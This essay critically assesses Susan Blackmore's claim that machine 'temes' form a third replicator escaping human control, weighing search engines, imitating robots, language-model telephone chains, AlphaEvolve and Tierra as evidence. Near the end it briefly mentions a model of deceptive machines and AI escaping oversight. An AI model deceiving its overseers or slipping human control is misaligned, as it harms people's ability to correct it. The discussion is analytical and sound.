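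Blackmore wrote in her closing response on the forum that the real test of a third replicator would be whether it gave "any useful testable predictions" or helped people understand what was going on. This was the right standard, but neither the essay nor the discussion produced a prediction that met it. She could have predicted, for example, that lineages selected only by machines would get steadily better at being copied, in ways that no programmer had intended. Unlike the remark that information seems to be multiplying, that prediction could turn out to be false.

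In *Memetic Sophistry* (2010), Benzon accuses Blackmore of switching between two ideas of what a meme is. He says she sometimes treats memes as agents that use people to get themselves copied. When challenged, she calls them just songs, stories and emails that people deal with, but then she describes them as competing again. Tyler replied in the comments that anyone who accepts "selfish" genes should accept selfish memes too, and he is right about the metaphor. But Benzon's main objection is that biologists can replace the metaphor with a detailed account of what genes do, while memeticists have no such account of what happens in a mind. Temes would at least have an advantage here, because engineers know exactly how a computer copies a file.

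### Consciousness, understanding and the singularity

William Mullins wondered how the Internet could recognise competition between ideas, let alone referee it. That seemed to him to presume some self-awareness, though he allowed that it might not. Robert Faught wrote that a computer processes symbols but understands nothing, because understanding requires somebody who understands. He argued that an organism that understands its surroundings better is more likely to survive, and that genius comes from building understanding on understanding, not information on information. He proposed a fourth replicator, the unit of understanding, and thought the whole argument was meaningless without it.

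Blackmore replied that consciousness was a distraction. She thought it mattered who copied what, from whom and why, but not whether they did so consciously. In her view, genius is a clever brain recombining and altering old memes, and consciousness plays no causal part in it. She also thought machines could understand things if they interacted with the physical world. They might come to believe they were conscious selves, but that belief would be a by-product of how they modelled themselves and would not drive their evolution. In *Consciousness in meme machines*, Blackmore (2003) had already argued that any machine able to imitate would acquire the illusion of being conscious, as people do.

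Blackmore's claim that consciousness has no effect on what people create is stronger than her argument requires, and many philosophers would dispute it. She needs only that evolution can happen without consciousness, as it does in bacteria. She also told Faught that she disagreed entirely about the relevance of understanding, but if Jablonka and Lamb are right that people imitate with a purpose in mind, understanding affects which variants arise and which ones people pass on. Even so, Faught doesn't need a fourth replicator to make his point. Good eyesight also helps animals survive, but it isn't considered a replicator, because it is the genes for building eyes that get copied.

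In his 2009 post, Novella was struck by how closely Blackmore's ideas matched those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a "singularity", a point at which technology improves so fast that it transforms civilisation in ways nobody can imagine. Kurzweil argues that information builds on information, so each stage, from chemistry to life to culture to technology, moves faster than the last. Novella observed that both writers expected technology soon to drive its own development without people's direct help. But Kurzweil also expected people to merge with their machines, and Novella pointed out that human brains might then always play some part in the process.

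In 2010 a forum commenter called Ron Randall brought up Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Blackmore replied that she saw many similarities to her own idea, but that Kurzweil emphasises intelligence and mostly talks about individual people or combinations of people and machines. She was thinking of evolution in cyberspace, with replicators that build themselves new kinds of bodies, perhaps virtual ones. Kurzweil's argument depends on machines becoming very clever, while Blackmore's requires only that they copy, vary and select, which quite stupid machines might manage. A computer worm that mutated and spread by itself for years would therefore support her case even if it never became intelligent.

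## Evidence from experiments and working systems

### One search request

Blackmore's main example of a machine that copies, varies and selects is the search engine. She writes on the forum that each request brings up a new combination of pages, which the engine selects using "its own clever algorithms" and the record of earlier searches and links. Google explains the process in a guide for website owners, and one of the guide's examples, a search for "bicycle repair shops", can be used to follow the whole process.

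Google copies web pages long before anyone types the query. There is no central register of pages, so a program called Googlebot revisits known pages, follows their links to new ones and downloads what it finds. An algorithm determines which sites it visits, how often, and how many pages it fetches from each. Machines copy billions of pages this way, but someone at the bicycle shop wrote the shop's page, and people made many of the links that lead Googlebot to it. Site owners can also send Google a list of their pages or tell Googlebot not to crawl their sites.

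Next, Google groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one as the version it may show. Here a machine chooses between near-identical copies, which is the closest the process comes to competition between variants of one text. But the chosen page only gets the place in the results and doesn't go on to leave more copies than the others.

When someone in Paris types the query, the engine narrows its index to tens of thousands of candidates, scores hundreds of them more closely and shows about ten. Someone in Hong Kong gets different shops. People's earlier choices shape the scores, though nobody picks the ten by hand. A ranking system called Navboost records which results people clicked after a given query. According to the court ruling quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, Google trains Navboost on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide,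 as much data as its rival Bing receives in more than 17 years. Engineers also influence the scores. A court exhibit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* describes them "hand crafting" ranking signals, which means studying the data and working out what thresholds to set.

Newer ranking systems need far less of this data, about a billion examples compared with up to a trillion for older ones, and they can handle queries with no click history. That moves some of the judgement from people to machines, as Blackmore expected. But Google still trains these systems partly on clicks, so people's preferences still determine much of what is selected, though less directly.

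The results page then disappears. If a second person in Paris makes the same search, the engine builds a new page from its index instead of copying the first one. Blackmore is right that each page may be a new combination, but later pages aren't copied from it. The first searcher's click can still affect later results. If they chose the third shop on the list, that shop may rank higher next time. Its page will then get more readers, but it won't be copied more unless one of those readers copies it. A search engine on its own therefore has no lineage of results pages and is mostly a very powerful filter on memes.

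Blackmore came close to admitting this on the forum. David Ellis had written that search and Wikipedia let him dig for information and make connections in ways he couldn't have imagined 15 years earlier. Blackmore asked whether his digging involved temes yet, because he was "still the one wanting and choosing the information". She said the crucial step would come when artificial systems did similar digging "for their own purposes". This standard is stricter than the essay's, and a person searching Google doesn't meet it.

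By September 2015, Blackmore had a better version of the example, in a Guardian article that survives in Adom Online's reprint, *It's too late to give machines ethics*. She points out that other software can also use Google, copying the material it selects and passing it on to further programs. Suppose a program copies the top results for bicycle repair, shuffles the sentences and publishes the new versions on a hundred websites. Googlebot crawls the sites, and the program starts again from whichever of its own pages ranked highest. Those texts would form a lineage, with one machine copying and varying them and another selecting, although human clicks would still influence the ranking. Nothing makes this technically impossible, and spammers have an obvious motive to try it. But Blackmore describes only the possibility, without naming a program that does this or following a single text through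 two rounds.

Her other examples each lack variation or leave some of the selection to people. Programs that recombine old texts into essays or poems supply variation, but usually a person decides which results to keep. Automated spam sites copy and vary text for search engines to rank, but their owners decide which tricks to repeat. Viruses and worms abandoned by their creators keep copying themselves and form lineages, but most never vary, so there are no differences for selection to act on.

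### Robots that imitate one another

Winfield offered a much better candidate in a postscript to his forum comment. At the Bristol Robotics Lab, a group of small mobile robots imitated one another's behaviour. They could see and hear each other only through their own sensors, so they copied imperfectly, and this supplied variation. Each robot chose which of the behaviours it had observed to perform, which Winfield counted as selection. He also saw inherited features in behaviours that had passed through many rounds of imitation. So robots did the copying, the varying and the selecting, and a lineage formed. (In case anyone was worried, he added, their batteries lasted only about an hour and a half.)

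Winfield doesn't say there how a robot made its choice, and this matters. If a robot picks at random from what it has seen, no behaviour is more likely than another to be its pick. Selection can still happen, because some movements are easier to copy than others. Suppose the robots pick a simple turn and an elaborate loop equally often, but get the turn right 95% of the time and the loop only 80% of the time. Leaving the botched copies aside, the ratio of turns to loops then grows by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, in every round. If they start level, turns outnumber loops by ten to one when

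$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.80}\right)^{n} = 10, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.1875} \approx 13.4$$

so it takes about 14 rounds, without anyone having programmed a preference for turns. This is a small instance of the kind of prediction that Blackmore's essay lacked, that information which only machines select will get better at being copied. Robots are a good place to test it, since an experimenter can record every attempt at imitation and see which movements survive.

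Blackmore had followed the project with delight and was tempted to count the robots among the first autonomous teme machines. They are good evidence that the whole process can run in machines without a person judging the variants. They provide little evidence about whether it had begun anywhere else, because Winfield's group built them to study imitation and there may have been nothing like them on the Internet in 2010.

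### Language models that rewrite each other's text

Since 2023, researchers have run comparable experiments on language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing. They use a transmission chain, in which each participant receives the previous participant's version and passes on a new one, as in the game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method to study how memories change in retelling. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that chains of human participants have since produced structured languages and musical structure.

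*Human-like content biases in Large Language Models*, Stubbersfield and Acerbi's evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in September 2023, summarises five experiments that repeated earlier human studies with ChatGPT in place of people. When it rewrote the material, ChatGPT showed much the same biases as people do, towards gender stereotypes, bad news, threats, social information and things that defy common sense about biology. ChatGPT did all the rewriting, but it presumably learned these biases from human texts. If so, people's past choices still shaped the machine's output, as they do with Navboost.

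Later experiments used longer chains. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers passed a story through 50 model agents, one after another. The story stayed the same through several agents, changed in a burst, then became stable again. From about the 14th agent to the 41st, the versions seemed to stay close in meaning. The researchers call the result preliminary, and it comes from a single chain.

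A group at the French institute Inria looked for such sticking points more systematically in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). They tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were at each step. Biases too small to notice in one rewrite built up along the chain and pulled texts towards particular states, which the group calls attractors. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, and it depended on the starting text, the instructions, the model and its size.

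It is tempting to call this evolution in machines, but a simple chain lacks one of the three steps. Suppose that a model adds a happy ending to 10% of the stories that lack one and removes it from 2% of those that have one. If $p$ is the share of stories with happy endings, the share after the next rewrite is

$$p' = 0.98\,p + 0.10\,(1 - p)$$

If no stories have happy endings at the start, about 71% have them after 15 rewrites, and the share levels off at $0.10/0.12$, or about 83%. But every story has exactly one successor, so no version has outcompeted another. Happy endings spread only because the model keeps changing stories to end happily.

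People's copies of Sperber's star drift in the same way, so the chain experiments extend his objection to machines. To add selection, an experimenter would have to make versions compete, for instance by showing each model five texts and having it pass on only two. A text that was repeatedly passed on would then have something like the fitness on which Blackmore's argument depends.

The chains do test well whether information survives repeated machine copying. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), researchers repeatedly translated documents through a series of languages and back to the original, with a model drawn at random for each translation, and found that repeated generation distorts the information. Language models therefore supply plenty of variation, which digital copying otherwise lacks because servers normally pass files on intact. But repeated copying by a language model may also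 erase whatever small advantage a variant had.

A model told to be accurate will presumably change a text less than one told to tell a good story. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) therefore re-ran an earlier telephone game under three sets of instructions, using 20 starting texts, chains of 15 agents and five runs per text. One set left out any mention of accuracy and simply told the model to relay the message. This is a sensible control, because if the wording of the instructions affects how much the text changes, the experimenter is causing some of what looks like machine culture.

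*Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes the longest of these chains, with 100 rewrites. The models kept no memory between steps, so anything that lasted had to be in the text itself, as a replicator's information should be. The researchers gave people either the original or the version produced by the 100th step. They conclude that such chains filter information rather than relay it neutrally, and that readers may fail to notice the changes or may even reward them. If readers reward a rewritten text by sharing it, they add the selection that the chain lacked. The text then spreads as a meme again, which is the mixed case that Tyler found awkward for the idea of a separate third replicator.

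### Programs that improve other programs

Outside the laboratory, machines already contribute to human culture. Image generators add new variants, and language models pass on knowledge. Go programs have led people to explore unfamiliar parts of the game. These contributions usually still spread through people. For example, a professional Go player sees a program's move, thinks it's good and plays it, and other professionals copy her.

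In a genetic algorithm, a computer holds a population of candidate solutions, tests them, copies the better ones with random changes and repeats the cycle, so the whole lineage can stay inside the machine. In her 2024 encyclopedia chapter, Blackmore treats these algorithms as a sign that cultural evolution is discovering the use of random variation. Computer scientists were running them decades before 2010. The candidate solutions are temes by either of the definitions she gave on the forum, so the third replicator already existed well before she wrote the essay. To exclude them, she would have to add a condition about who sets the test.

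Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a system of this kind. A user supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. Language models propose changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new version and stores the promising ones in a database, from which it draws examples for the models to improve on in the next round. One result was a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. The rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another result sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses.

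AlphaEvolve meets Blackmore's three-step test far more clearly than a search engine does. Machines copy the programs, vary them and select among them, and a program can inherit an improvement from an ancestor many rounds back. The Gemini result resembles her idea that replicators and their copying machinery evolve together. But people write the tests used to select the programs. Google's engineers wanted their data centres to waste less capacity, so a program that copied itself well but wasted more would have scored badly and died out. This is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, except that the breeder writes down the standard once and a machine applies it thousands of times.

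This selection happens "without human judgment" in the sense that nobody looks at each variant, and the winning program may contain ideas that no engineer had. But a person decided what counts as winning. The AlphaEvolve programs meet Blackmore's 2010 wording, which concerns only who carries out the selection, but not her 2024 wording, which also requires independence from human control.

Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processing time. Ray set no task or test, and programs that left more copies became more common. Soon there were parasites, shorter programs that had lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours'. Tierra is strong evidence that digital information can evolve for nobody's benefit, but it is not evidence of a takeover, because Ray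 wrote the first program and the rules, and none of the programs could run outside the simulation.

### What Blackmore has said about AI since 2015

Blackmore began applying the idea directly to artificial intelligence in 2015. In *The Next Replicator* (Blackmore, 2015), her answer to Edge's question about machines that think, she argued that researchers are wrong to imagine they can design a machine's motives. "Evolution, not intelligent design, is sculpting the way they will think," she wrote. She compared the growing network of phones and servers to the human brain, which evolution also built piece by piece, keeping useful additions.

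This comparison leaves out the people who found the additions useful. They bought the phones because they wanted them, so by her own definition the phones' designs are memes. She also mentions that phone production had overtaken the birth rate and that people were uploading 100 hours of video to the Internet every minute. Those numbers show how fast copying was growing, but people had made most of the videos and chose which ones to watch. Her reference to programs that write other programs "that no human can understand or track" is more relevant. She named no such program then, and AlphaEvolve now fits only half of her description, because machines write its programs but engineers can read and check them.

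In her Guardian article of that September, Blackmore used the argument to claim that people who were worried about AI had mistaken the threat. Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had all warned of its dangers, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted to give any superintelligent machine goals compatible with human survival. Blackmore instead feared the whole network of hardware, software and data that people add to every day, and she held that nobody can give human values to a system like that. Hassabis wanted to debate the ethics decades before there was anything to worry about, but she thought it was already time to worry.

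Blackmore has a point about the network, which has no single owner who could set its goals. But the systems inside it do have owners, and AlphaEvolve's tests show one way owners put their own aims into an evolving process. Those aims may still go wrong, as Harris's model of deceptive machines shows. That is a reason to worry about badly chosen tests, which is much closer to Bostrom's concern than Blackmore allowed.

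Blackmore has held the same view since. In Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017), she wrote that "replicator power" had created artificial intelligences just as it had human intelligence, and that these AIs might yet give rise to even faster replicators. She took the subject back to New Scientist in *The new evolution* (September 2023), about ten months after the release of ChatGPT, again starting from genes and memes as selfish replicators.

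Her 2024 chapter gives the most specific evidence of these later pieces. She cites the rapid growth of AI, and systems that communicate with one another without human intervention, as signs that the third replicator is escaping human control, and she says that nobody can now stop the process. Communication between machines is copying, and with language models it also brings variation. But the telephone experiments had both copying and variation without selection. Her evidence would be much stronger if the machines' choices among messages were making some spread at the expense of others, round after round.
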